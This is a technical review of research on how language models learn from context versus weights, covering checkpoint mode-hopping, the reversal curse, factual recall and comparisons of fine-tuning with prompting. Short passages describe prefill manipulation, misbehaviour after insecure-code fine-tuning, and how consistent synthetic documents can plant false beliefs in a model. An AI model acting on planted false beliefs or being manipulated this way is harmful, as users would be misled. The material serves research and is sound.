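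Between the thresholds, the network generalises first and memorises later. Above the upper threshold, it keeps generalising, apparently because it can't encode the chains well enough to retrieve any of them reliably. The generalising period grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance to the upper threshold, so halving that distance roughly quadruples the period. A network just below the upper threshold could therefore appear to generalise permanently in any experiment of practical length. The upper threshold is an extrapolation from this pattern.

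Variety can matter in other ways than the number of tasks. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, analysed sequences in which a trigger token appears twice, and the network must copy whatever followed it the first time. In training, the number of filler tokens before the first trigger, $\ell$, always equalled the number between the first pair and the second trigger. The answer was therefore exactly halfway along, and a network could find it by position without looking at the trigger. Kawata and colleagues proved that the outcome depends on

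$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}$$

where $q_\ell$ is the probability of each length. If $\ell$ is always 10, $R$ is 1. If it is equally likely to be any number from 10 to 19, $R$ is about 0.14. Below a certain value of $R$, the network learns an induction head, and above a somewhat higher one it learns the shortcut and fails when the two gaps differ. More kinds of trigger token make the requirement stricter. The proof covers a one-layer network that takes one large gradient step on each of two weight matrices and already receives the previous token as part of each input.

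Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, solved the whole course of training for a single layer of linear attention. The weights move towards their final values along separate directions, each at a constant exponential rate set by the training prompts. A direction with a hundredth of another's rate takes a hundred times as long to cover half its remaining distance. With inputs of 20 numbers, the layer has 420 relevant weights. Training on fewer than 420 prompts leaves some directions without any signal, so the layer can fit its training data without learning the general method.

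Starting weights can also decide the outcome. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) proves that training on a broad class of copying and lookup tasks can be described with a few coordinates if the network starts in a particular region of weight space. When several circuits could solve the task, small changes in the starting point sometimes changed which one the network learned. In experiments, training from ordinary starting points approached this region, but the paper doesn't prove that it always will.

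Architecture can also shift the balance between learning from context and memorising. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, studied networks that reuse layers, either by running the same block repeatedly or by copying layers partway through training. On the Omniglot task, both types kept more of their in-context learning than an ordinary 12-layer transformer, but memorised less. The researchers also trained language models with a standard size of three billion parameters on the same text. Both types improved more than the ordinary model as the context grew, although the looped model still predicted text less well overall. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, encoded the examples and the query separately. Their networks did well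 on both Omniglot probes over a range of training data, but they have shown this only on artificial tasks.

### Sudden reversals in real pretraining

The small experiments suggest that a model might change strategy once or twice during training. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found that real language models can switch back and forth many times. They tested saved versions, or checkpoints, of OLMo3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and of Apertus with 8 and 70 billion, whose developers have released both the training data and the checkpoints. Each test has a tempting answer that differs from the right one:

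| Test | Prompt | Question | Tempting answer | Intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | Reviews with the labels swapped | A favourable review | Positive | Negative |
| Repeated answer | Equations whose solution is always 83 | 89 = 73 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Successive answers | 32 calculations with the answers 1, 2, 3 and so on | 68 − 62 | 33 | 6 |
| Plausibility | Obvious truths and falsehoods | Does silver conduct electricity better than copper? | No | Yes |
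| Intuition | No examples | A bat and ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more. What does the ball cost? | 10 cents | 5 cents |
| Identity | 90 to 102 facts about an unnamed historical figure | Who was this person's doctor? | None fixed | The doctor's name |

On the successive-answers test, OLMo3-32B scored 81% after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% at 2.19 trillion and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues call such reversals mode-hopping, and found them across the tests and in both model families. In the identity test with facts about Hitler, OLMo3-32B named him about 90% of the time from two trillion tokens onwards. But its accuracy on further questions about him swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints, though there were only five of these questions.

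Only the flipped-label test closely matches the competition between context and weights in the Omniglot experiments. In the repeated and successive tests, both answers depend on the context, because the model can either continue the pattern of answers or do the task that the examples demonstrate. The flipped-label results complicate the earlier finding by Wei and colleagues that larger models follow flipped labels more readily, because a neighbouring checkpoint of the same model might have followed them much less.

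The researchers ruled out several simple explanations:

- Accuracy on ten ordinary benchmarks stayed stable, so the models weren't losing their general abilities.
- Accuracy can exaggerate a small shift, because raising the wrong answer's probability from 49% to 51% turns a success into a failure. But the reversals also appeared in the difference between the two answers' probabilities.
- One more training step hardly changed the results, even with a large learning rate. A single update therefore doesn't explain the reversals, although a gradual drift over many updates still could.
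- Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them.
- The models had already trained on 9 to 90 times as much text as a standard rule for efficient training recommends, and the text was in random order. Too little training is therefore an unlikely cause.

Results on different tests usually didn't change together across checkpoints. On flipped labels, the correlation between two sets of film reviews was only 0.43, and the correlation between sentiment and topic tasks was close to zero. Results on paraphrases of the same reviews did change together. So a checkpoint doesn't have one mode that covers every task, although the correlations were higher in larger models.

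Wen and colleagues suggest that the cause is limited capacity. In their account, a model learns shallow circuits early in training, more general circuits later compete with them for space, and recent training data may determine which ones win. Larger models did follow the intended rule more often, as this conjecture predicts, but the study did not identify the competing circuits or measure how much capacity they used.

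The best evidence for the role of data comes from a small follow-up. The researchers selected data that had favoured either pattern-matching or the intended answers in the original run, then continued training an OLMo3-32B checkpoint on each selection. Both selections made the model's behaviour more stable in the expected direction, while with random data it kept fluctuating. They used the same successive-answers test to select the data and to evaluate its effect, so the method may not work for generalisation more broadly.

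They also looked for a measure of complexity that would identify the checkpoints that generalise well, but those checkpoints could have either simple or complex activations by these measures. The average correlations were between 0.35 and 0.56, but the researchers had picked the best layer for each measure, which gives 0.4 even with random numbers. Wurgaft and colleagues measure complexity differently, so this doesn't refute the trade-off they propose, but it does show how hard such a trade-off would be to apply to a real language model.

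The swings carry over to later training. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a series of checkpoints on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed Python function, and the models' ability to describe the function afterwards varied from one checkpoint to the next. After fine-tuning on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave outside coding too, some checkpoints became more likely to choose harmful answers and others slightly less likely.

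The researchers used their tests to pick two OLMo3-32B checkpoints, a strong one at 4.5 trillion tokens and a weak one at 4.9 trillion, and gave both the same further training on mathematics. The earlier checkpoint then scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After general training with some safety examples, the earlier checkpoint was also harder to manipulate by writing the opening words of a harmful answer for it. Its robustness score was 53%, compared with 21% for the later one. It also did better on these measures than the checkpoint from the end of pretraining. Later checkpoints did better on problems like those in the further training, so a developer who tested only on such problems would probably have chosen one of them.

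## What does a model learn, and fail to learn, from predicting text?

Pretraining teaches a model how to use its prompt and also stores facts in its weights, so a chatbot can name the capital of France without being given a document. The next-token loss teaches these facts only through the predictions that the training text requires, so the order and wording of a fact affect what the model learns.

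The smallest possible language model reads one token and predicts the next. Its weights form a table in which $\Theta_{xv}$ is the score for token $v$ after token $x$, and the scores in a row determine the probabilities. For a training text in which B follows A, the loss is $-\log p(B \mid A)$, and its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Theta_{Av}} = p(v \mid A) - \mathbb{1}[v = B], \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Theta_{xv}} = 0 \ \text{ for } x \neq A$$

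Suppose there are four tokens and all the scores start at zero, so every probability is 25%. One step of size 1 adds 0.75 to the score for B after A and subtracts 0.25 from each of the other scores in that row. The probability of B after A rises to about 48%. The probability of A after B depends on a different row, so it stays at 25%.

In a real network, tokens are vectors that pass through shared weights, so learning about one can affect another. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, analysed a model with the score $x^\top \Theta\, y$, where $x$ and $y$ are fixed random vectors. A step on "A B" now changes the reverse score too, but only in proportion to $x \cdot y$, which is close to zero because long random vectors are almost perpendicular. Zhu and colleagues trained this model on many pairs in both orders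 and on one pair in a single order. They proved that, with high probability,

$$\frac{\mathcal{L}^{\text{rev}}(t)}{\mathcal{L}^{\text{rev}}(0)} \geq \left(\frac{\mathcal{L}(t)}{\mathcal{L}(0)}\right)^{\epsilon}$$

where $\mathcal{L}^{\text{rev}}$ is the loss on the missing reversal, and $\epsilon$ can be as small as you like if the vectors are long enough. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, cutting the training loss to a thousandth of its starting value still leaves at least 93% of the reversal loss. A loss that treated both orders alike would be a poor solution, because a model that read "John is tall" would also learn to write "tall is John".

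### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed that large language models fail in this way too. They invented facts about celebrities and wrote 30 paraphrases of each. For 30 facts the name came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30 the description came first. A third set gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on all three sets and then asked about the one-way facts in new wordings:

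| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When Berglund and colleagues gave the models a description, the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the training set. This comparison could have detected partial learning that an exact-match test would miss. Larger models, more data and different training settings didn't help. Lampinen and colleagues got the same result with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which chose names that had been answers in training, whatever the description. Yet a model such as GPT-4 can easily reverse a statement in its prompt.

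Evidence from real facts is weaker. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of 1,000 celebrities, but given those parents' names, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. The second test used only pairs that GPT-4 had answered correctly in the first, which would produce a gap even without a reversal curse. Llama-1 models had a similar gap on the same pairs, although the selection didn't depend on their answers.

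More training text doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out that most facts are rare, so many of them may appear in only one order, even across the whole internet. They trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once with its words reversed but names kept intact, which greatly improved performance on reversals.

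### Is the curse inherent?

Transformers can learn to reverse facts under some conditions. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave every person and relation a single vector instead of a name made of several tokens. They trained the network on facts about one group of people in both directions and about another group in only one direction, then tested it on the missing reversals. Its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was between 0.81 and 0.98. The network may have succeeded because training could adjust the vectors, which are fixed in the proof by Zhu and colleagues.

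Wang and Sun suggest two reasons why names cause trouble. The network recognises a person's name in its early layers but produces one in its late layers, and nothing forces it to represent the person in the same way in both places. Similar names also interfere with each other. Suppose Anna Kowalska and Anna Novak have the representations $a$ and $b$, which a layer computes from neuron activations $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If $\eta$ is the step size, one gradient step changes Kowalska's representation by

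$$\Delta a = -\eta \lVert \alpha \rVert^2 \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} - \eta\, (\alpha \cdot \beta)\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b}$$

With $\alpha = (1, 1, 0)$ and $\beta = (0, 1, 1)$, the factors are 2 and 1, so a lesson about Novak changes Kowalska's representation half as much as an equally strong lesson about Kowalska. Wang and Sun got a network to learn reversals by training it to predict representations instead of tokens, but performance fell as more people shared a first or last name. The design also required knowing where in the network the representations were.

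In 2026, Ma, Huang and colleagues raised a one-billion-parameter model's success on reversals from near zero to 50% by changing its fine-tuning data (*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*). They also proved that a one-layer transformer can learn reversals from such data. The reversal curse is therefore not a fixed limit of left-to-right models, although ordinary one-way training still produced it.

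A model that can answer in both directions may have learned the fact twice. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested models that learn by filling in hidden words using context from both sides. These models could reverse facts only if training had required them to predict the first name as well as the second. Probes and distances between representations suggested that the models stored the two directions separately, with little sign of a single shared fact.

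### Facts that a model can recite but not use

Even in the original direction, a model can memorise a fact but fail to answer a question about it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people, then tested them on questions about the other half. The models' training had included the second group's biographies but no questions about them.

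| Biographies in pretraining | Accuracy on questions |
|---|---|
| One per person, always in the same order | 9.7% |
| One per person, in one random order | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, always in the same order | 41% |
| Five wordings, in random orders | 96.6% |

When trained on one biography per person, the models could predict the memorised text almost perfectly. Even a larger model trained on 1,350 passes through the biographies couldn't answer the questions. The exception was the birth date, which always came straight after the name. Models got it right 33% of the time.

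Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why. In a model trained on single biographies, a probe placed early in the text identified the employer only about 2% of the time, while one placed just before the employer's name was right almost every time. The model had apparently learned that someone with a particular birth date, university and subject works at Meta, rather than that Anya Forger does. A question containing only her name leaves out most of those cues. When a model was trained on five shuffled versions of each biography, the other details before the employer varied but the person's name was always there, and a probe could identify the employer almost as soon as that name had appeared.

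Training on varied biographies of some people also improved answers about people with only one biography. Including questions in pretraining helped too. Models trained on single biographies together with questions about half of the people reached 86.6% accuracy on questions about the other half. So a developer who wants a model to know a rare fact would do better to rewrite it several ways before training than to rely on later fine-tuning to make it usable.

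### Conclusions that no document states

Models can also learn things that none of their training documents contain. In out-of-context reasoning, a model draws conclusions from facts that are stored in its weights but absent from the prompt. In an early example, researchers fine-tuned models on descriptions such as "Pangolin AI responds in German", and the models then answered in German when playing that chatbot.

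In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained models on data that implied a conclusion without stating it. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. One document might give its distance from Sydney as 16,900 kilometres, which places it only on a circle around Sydney. Several such distances identify it as Paris. After about 5,000 examples for each of five hidden cities, the models named the right city 56% of the time, with no examples in the prompt and no written reasoning. The models also gave 57% probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

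In another test, the models were trained on inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions with meaningless names. They could often write a correct definition, such as `x + 14`, even though they were trained to predict only numbers. They could also do this for unusual functions such as `x + 883`, so they weren't just recalling common examples. A third test used biased coins, where telling a 70% chance of heads from 80% with reasonable confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models' answers were often wrong, but models trained on the 80% coin consistently gave "0.8" more probability than models trained on the 70% coin did.

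These successes are consistent with the reversal curse. To predict distances from City 50337 to many places, a model can represent City 50337 much as it already represents Paris, and then use everything it has learned about Paris. An invented composer has no such existing counterpart. The functions are harder to reconcile with the curse, because the models could work out an input from an output and name a function from its definition. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models were applying what they had already learned about inverting simple functions.

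Combining two newly learned facts is much harder. When the models had to apply one hidden function to the result of another, they beat the baseline by only 6%, although they had been trained on such combinations of other functions. The food question also needs two steps, but the model had already learned what people eat in France during pretraining.

The table of scores shows why two-step inference is difficult. Training on "A B" raises the score for B after A, and training on "B C" raises the score for C after B, but neither raises the score for C after A. Zhu and colleagues proved a version of this result for one-layer transformers under certain assumptions. If the model writes B first, it can then produce C, because B is in the context and the training on "B C" applies. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) treat failures at reversal and multi-step inference as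 cases of one general weakness: training teaches a model what its current task needs, but often not what the same text implies for other tasks. They propose retrieval as a remedy.

Treutlein and colleagues asked whether a developer could keep a model from learning something dangerous by deleting every document that states it. They found that a model can sometimes infer unstated information from scattered hints. However, nearly every example in their datasets was relevant, and they thought 2024's models were unlikely to make the more complex inferences that would matter for safety. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, so that judgement may not hold for the much stronger models of 2026. Later work extended the idea to a model's own behaviour. For instance, models fine-tuned on insecure code can describe their code as insecure, according to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on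 Sports Team Preferences* (2026).

### How facts enter the weights

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small transformers on invented biographies and tested them on wordings they hadn't seen for each person. The models first learned which answers were common overall. Their loss then plateaued for a long time at the lowest level possible without information about individuals. With 100 equally common employers, for example, that level would be $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. Finally, the models began to learn who worked where. The length of the plateau was almost proportional to the number of people.

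During the plateau, the networks were building the attention patterns they needed for recall. When a network predicts the wrong employer for someone, the correction has to reach the part that processes the person's name. Until attention connects the prediction to the name, much of the correction goes to irrelevant words. To test this, Zucchet and colleagues trained a new network using attention patterns from one that had already passed the plateau, and the new network had no plateau.

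The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared more often than others, but the network then learned the rare people more slowly. The network stored more knowledge in its weights when the researchers trained it on a small group first and added everyone else later.

As soon as the networks had learned facts about individuals, they began to give confident wrong answers about people who were not in the training data. Fine-tuning them on new people damaged their recall of the old ones within a few hundred steps, before they had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning data helped only partly. The attention patterns hardly changed, so the damage was probably in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and store much of the factual knowledge. A tiny network with no attention showed the same pattern of forgetting.

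Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found a similar problem with real facts in PaLM 2. They asked each question 170 times with different prompts and sampling, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. In fine-tuning, the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on other questions closely followed

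$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\, \frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\, \frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

where $|D|$ is the number of training examples and each $N$ counts the examples of that type that the model has learned so far. Suppose half the examples are unknown. When the model has learned 90% of the known examples and 10% of the unknown ones, the formula gives 39.8%. Once it has learned them all, accuracy falls to 36.4%. Stopping early therefore avoids most of the harm, but it also means that the model hasn't learned most of the new facts.

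Training only on unknown facts was much worse, and by the end accuracy on questions that the original model had reliably answered fell to 55.8%. The model may have been learning how to respond as well as what to say. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a finding that fine-tuned models answer unfamiliar questions the way they were trained to answer other unfamiliar questions. If those training answers were all confident statements of fact, the model will answer new unfamiliar questions confidently too.

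### When one fact spreads

A single new text can also affect answers to unrelated questions. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on a strange passage about hurricanes that associated joy with the colour vermilion. Afterwards, a model completed "The color of polluted water is" with "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". The researchers repeated the experiment separately for 1,320 texts and measured

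$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{unrelated prompt})}{p_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{unrelated prompt})}\right]$$

This is a ratio, so a high score doesn't always mean the model uses the word often. If training raises the probability of "vermilion" from 0.001% to 0.1%, the score is 100, but the word is still rare.

The best predictor of spreading was how surprising the keyword was in its passage before training. If the model gave it a probability below about one in a thousand, the word tended to spread, and above that it mostly didn't. This pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and three presentations of a text were enough to produce it. Spreading was much weaker across topics, so a learned colour word mostly affected answers about colours. Surprise predicted spreading much less well when the text was in the prompt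 instead of the training data.

One explanation is that a surprising word needs a larger change to the weights. Spreading increased along with memorisation in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma, and Sun and colleagues say they don't yet know the mechanism. They found two ways to reduce spreading. Rewriting a passage so that it led up to the surprising word more gradually cut the score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in the other two. This is good evidence that surprise causes spreading, since the facts in the passage stayed the same. Discarding the largest 8% of the weight updates cut the score by 96% in PaLM 2, and the model still memorised the passage.

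### Teaching facts with synthetic documents

In synthetic document fine-tuning, developers use one model to write many documents about a fact and then train another model on them. This can give the fact the variety that Allen-Zhu and Li found necessary. *Believe It or Not* (2025) examined which features of the documents make a model accept a false claim. The most important were consistency across the documents and clear reinforcement of the claim. Realism mattered much less, and replacing invented experts and institutions with famous ones, or removing them, made little difference. Plainer language weakened the belief somewhat, especially when the test was technical.

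The result on experts is surprising because earlier work had suggested that models learn during training to give more weight to sources that look reliable. If the result holds more widely, a large set of consistent but false documents could mislead a model even without imitating a reliable source.

Safety researchers use the method to give models background knowledge for tests, such as how the models are being trained. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) reports that some have also added synthetic documents to earlier stages of training to instil values. Repeating a planted claim is weak evidence that a model has absorbed it, so researchers also question the model over several turns, check whether it uses the claim in wider reasoning, and probe whether its activations represent the claim as true.

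## Given the same data, does context or fine-tuning generalise better?

The reversal curse suggests that a model can do more with a fact in its prompt than with the same fact in its weights. But in other comparisons, fine-tuning has matched or beaten in-context learning. The results disagree partly because some comparisons were unfair and partly because the studies tested different kinds of generalisation.

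### What a fair comparison needs

Early comparisons often used a different model for each method. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) describes a study that found in-context learning more robust. The researchers in that study prompted GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, with a few examples, and fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on a full dataset. The difference in robustness could therefore come from the model, the data or the method.

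Mosbach and colleagues compared fine-tuning and in-context learning on the same OPT models, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and gave each method 16 examples. One task was to decide whether one sentence implies another. The out-of-distribution test used pairs with the same words but different meanings, such as "The lawyer thanked the doctor" and "The doctor thanked the lawyer", which a model that only looks for shared words would get wrong. With one of the training datasets, fine-tuning was 12 percentage points more accurate than in-context learning at 6.7 billion parameters and 11 points more accurate at 13 billion, but 2 points less accurate at 30 billion.

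For those figures, the researchers chose each fine-tuned model's checkpoint by its accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs. When they chose by accuracy on the out-of-distribution test itself, smaller models also did well. That method uses information a developer may not have, although in one experiment 50 examples from the out-of-distribution test were enough to pick a good checkpoint.

Poorly chosen settings can also decide which method appears to generalise better. Two studies favoured in-context learning, but Ghosh and colleagues criticise them for fine-tuning too briefly. One trained for only one epoch (a single pass over the data) and the other for two to five. In-context learning also has settings to choose, such as the wording of the prompt and the number of examples.

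Many researchers choose the settings using a large set of extra labelled examples, which a developer with only 30 examples doesn't have. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) instead uses each example twice. The model first predicts the example's answer, which tests the current settings, and then trains on that example. The sum of the prediction losses is the prequential code length from the work on Occam's razor, so this method favours settings that help the model learn quickly from little data.

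The metric also has to mean the same thing for both methods. The next-token loss on a test string doesn't, because an in-context learner reads the string after a long list of examples, whereas a fine-tuned model reads it alone and with different weights. Ghosh and colleagues instead measure how well a model tells correct strings from incorrect ones. They take strings that obey a grammar, break the rules with a single edit, and compute

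$$\text{AUC} = P\big(\text{loss}(s) < \text{loss}(s')\big)$$

where $s$ is a random correct string and $s'$ is a random incorrect one. Suppose three correct strings have losses of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, and three incorrect ones have losses of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The correct string has the lower loss in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. Guessing would give 0.5. If the prompt format added 2 to every loss, the AUC would stay the same.

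### Rules or resemblance

Even with perfect matching, "better" depends on which generalisation the tester wants. In the earlier blocks example, a blue cube stays put on the table and a red sphere rolls off. If the learner also sees a blue sphere stay put, then colour, but not shape, explains all three cases.

Rule-based generalisation relies on the fewest features that explain the data, so it predicts that a red cube will roll off. Exemplar-based generalisation compares the red cube with each example on every feature. The red cube has the same colour as the sphere that rolled off and the same shape as the cube that stayed, so the result is a tie.

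Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, ran this test on small transformers, using pairs of random vectors instead of colours and shapes. A transformer that learned the examples through its weights followed the rule, but one trained to learn from context, with the examples in its prompt, chose the two labels about equally often, as an exemplar-based learner would.

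Chan and colleagues also tested language models, giving them colour and shape words with nonsense labels. In context, a model with 70 billion parameters was partly rule-based, one with 7 billion was less so, and one with 1 billion was almost purely exemplar-based. Training a small transformer on prompts that required a rule also made it rule-based in context. In-context learning therefore isn't inherently exemplar-based, and pretraining can change how it generalises. The researchers didn't fine-tune the language models, so they couldn't say whether context and fine-tuning still generalised differently in those models.

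### Drawing conclusions from stated facts

Lampinen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could draw conclusions from new facts. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the documents in its prompt, then tested it on statements that followed from the documents but didn't appear in them. Most of the facts used nonsense words so that the model couldn't have learned the answers in pretraining.

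The largest difference was on the facts about invented celebrities from the original reversal experiments. Gemini reversed these facts almost perfectly with the whole dataset in the prompt, but its accuracy was near zero after ordinary fine-tuning.

The gap between in-context learning and fine-tuning was smaller when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge, in this case a hierarchy of invented categories and properties. For example, if the documents include the facts that trels are a kind of mab and that mabs have tails, it follows that trels have tails. In-context learning was still better on the whole, but fine-tuned models also got some of the reversals right. One possible reason is that related facts appeared in different forms in other documents. Such variety also helped in the experiments on biographies.

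Questions about held-out categories were much harder. The documents contained almost nothing about these categories except their place in the hierarchy, so the model had to infer everything else from that. In-context learning had little advantage over fine-tuning on these questions.

In-context learning also depended on familiar words. Its accuracy on reversals fell considerably when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense. Model size mattered too, and with a smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, in-context learning was worse than ordinary fine-tuning on some questions, including two-step conclusions like the one about trels.

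The researchers then used in-context learning to improve fine-tuning. Before training, they prompted a language model to write down what the documents implied. In one version, the model worked from a single sentence, and its prompt included an example of how to turn "trillips are taller than zax" into several other statements, such as "zax are shorter than trillips". In another, the model saw all the documents and wrote out what one of them implied in light of the rest. The researchers added the model's statements to the fine-tuning data.

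These additions only state what the original documents already implied, but they supply the missing reversal as training text in which "zax" comes first. Golovneva and colleagues had reversed the words mechanically, whereas this method can also add conclusions that combine several facts. It consistently improved fine-tuning, even on rephrasings of facts already in the training data, and in some tests fine-tuning with the additions did better than in-context learning.

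Splitting the augmented documents into separate sentences for training helped further. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a model learns less from a sentence when the text before it already makes it likely. In the table model from the reversal curse, the score for the correct token rises in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. If an earlier paraphrase raises $p$ from 0.02 to 0.9, $1 - p$ falls from 0.98 to 0.1, so the score rises only about a tenth as much as it would without the paraphrase.

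### Learning a new language

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether a model could learn the patterns in a set of strings without any instructions. The strings in their main language are made of digits. One kind of segment is 31 or 123, then 87 or 987, then 65 or 645, so 318765 is correct but 318766 isn't. These segments combine into strings of roughly 50 tokens.

The experiments used 18 open models from six families, with between 0.5 and 13 billion parameters, and up to 1,024 training strings. They used the best of up to 50 epochs for fine-tuning and the best number of repetitions of the examples for in-context learning. Repeating the examples usually made in-context learning worse, because the copies took up space that new examples could have used.

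With enough examples, every fine-tuned model reached an AUC above 0.99 on new strings from the same language. In-context learning varied much more. With up to 32 examples, which fit in every model's context window, the best families averaged 0.78 and the Llama 3 models only 0.59. Newer or larger models weren't always better at it. Llama 2 7B did better than Llama 3.1 8B, and Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model did better than its 12-billion one. In-context learning came close to fine-tuning in a few models, but fine-tuning usually did better, and more examples generally widened the gap. Given more and more examples, models with long context windows eventually stopped improving, and they got worse near the window's limit.

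For the out-of-distribution test, Ghosh and colleagues changed between one and five rules of the grammar, for example by replacing the segment 123 with 132. In-context learning and fine-tuning did about equally well, and both did well only when a single rule had changed. Nothing in the training strings suggests that 132 should be correct, so a learner that knew the original language perfectly would treat it as an error. The test therefore measures how far a learned grammar tolerates changes. It differs from tests of reversed facts, where the correct answer follows from what the model has read.

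To compare inductive biases, the researchers measured how strongly the two methods' losses correlated across the same test strings. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the models saw more examples, so the methods increasingly differed in which strings were hard to predict. The correlation doesn't directly measure which rule a model would follow under each method when several fit the data. If both methods had learned the language perfectly, their losses would be identical, so the differences must come from errors in what at least one of them learned.

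In-context learning was also more sensitive than fine-tuning to the choice of symbols. With the same grammar, it did worst when the strings were made of tokens that had barely appeared in pretraining, a drop that fine-tuning largely avoided. Lampinen and colleagues found a similar drop with nonsense names.

Ghosh and colleagues also repeated the comparison on one of the datasets Mosbach and colleagues used, in which the model judges whether one sentence implies another. Fine-tuning did better on both familiar and new genres of text. However, this dataset has the drawbacks of real text that led Ghosh and colleagues to use artificial languages.

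### More examples favour fine-tuning

Bornschein and colleagues found that the better method can depend on how much data there is. They used 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of problems that language models found difficult in 2022, and kept 100 examples of each task for testing. For Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters, the average accuracies were:

| Method | 30 training examples | About 150 training examples |
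|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | 57.1% | 56.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 52.8% | 69.7% |
| Both together | 68.7% | 78.7% |

The in-context learning results are the best from several prompt lengths, which gives that method an advantage in the comparison. To combine the methods, the researchers fine-tuned the model on prompts that contained worked examples, then gave it examples again in the test. The combination was also best on average for the models with 2 and 27 billion parameters. However, fine-tuning overtook in-context learning later in some cases than in others. On a separate set of 11 language tasks with at most 100 examples each, the two were almost equal for the larger models.

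Lampinen and colleagues found a similar pattern using a mathematical procedure they invented, loosely based on taking derivatives. It turns $3^x$ into $x^3$ and changes a sum into a difference, so $3^x + 5^x$ becomes $x^3 - x^5$. In-context learning was generally better with few examples but barely improved with more, while fine-tuning kept improving. The experiment was exploratory, with only three fine-tuning datasets of each size.

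More examples don't help with every kind of generalisation, though, as the reversal curse shows. Fine-tuning a model on a thousand examples of the kind of prediction it needs to make can improve generalisation more than fine-tuning it on as many restatements of a fact.

### Drawing a boundary

Two methods can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used a task small enough to check every possible answer. Each input is a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, representing a point on a grid. A straight line divides the grid, and points are labelled "Baz" on one side and "Rud" on the other. The researchers gave Llama 3 8B up to 200 examples of each label, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, then asked it to label all 10,000 points.

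Both methods learned at similar speeds and reached similar accuracy, but they produced different maps of the grid. In context, the model tended to answer as if the question were which of the two numbers was larger. Suppose the true line passes through (50, 50) at an angle of 30° to the horizontal axis. When the first number is 80, the line is at about 67, so the point (80, 70) is above it. A model that compares the two numbers would put this point below the line, because 70 is less than 80.

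The researchers measured this preference by fitting a line to the model's answers. The fitted line was too steep when the true angle was 30° and too shallow when it was 60°. Both errors move the line towards 45°, where comparing the numbers gives the right answer. This preference was weaker with fine-tuning. Both methods were more accurate at 45°, and also at 0° and 90°, where only one of the numbers matters.

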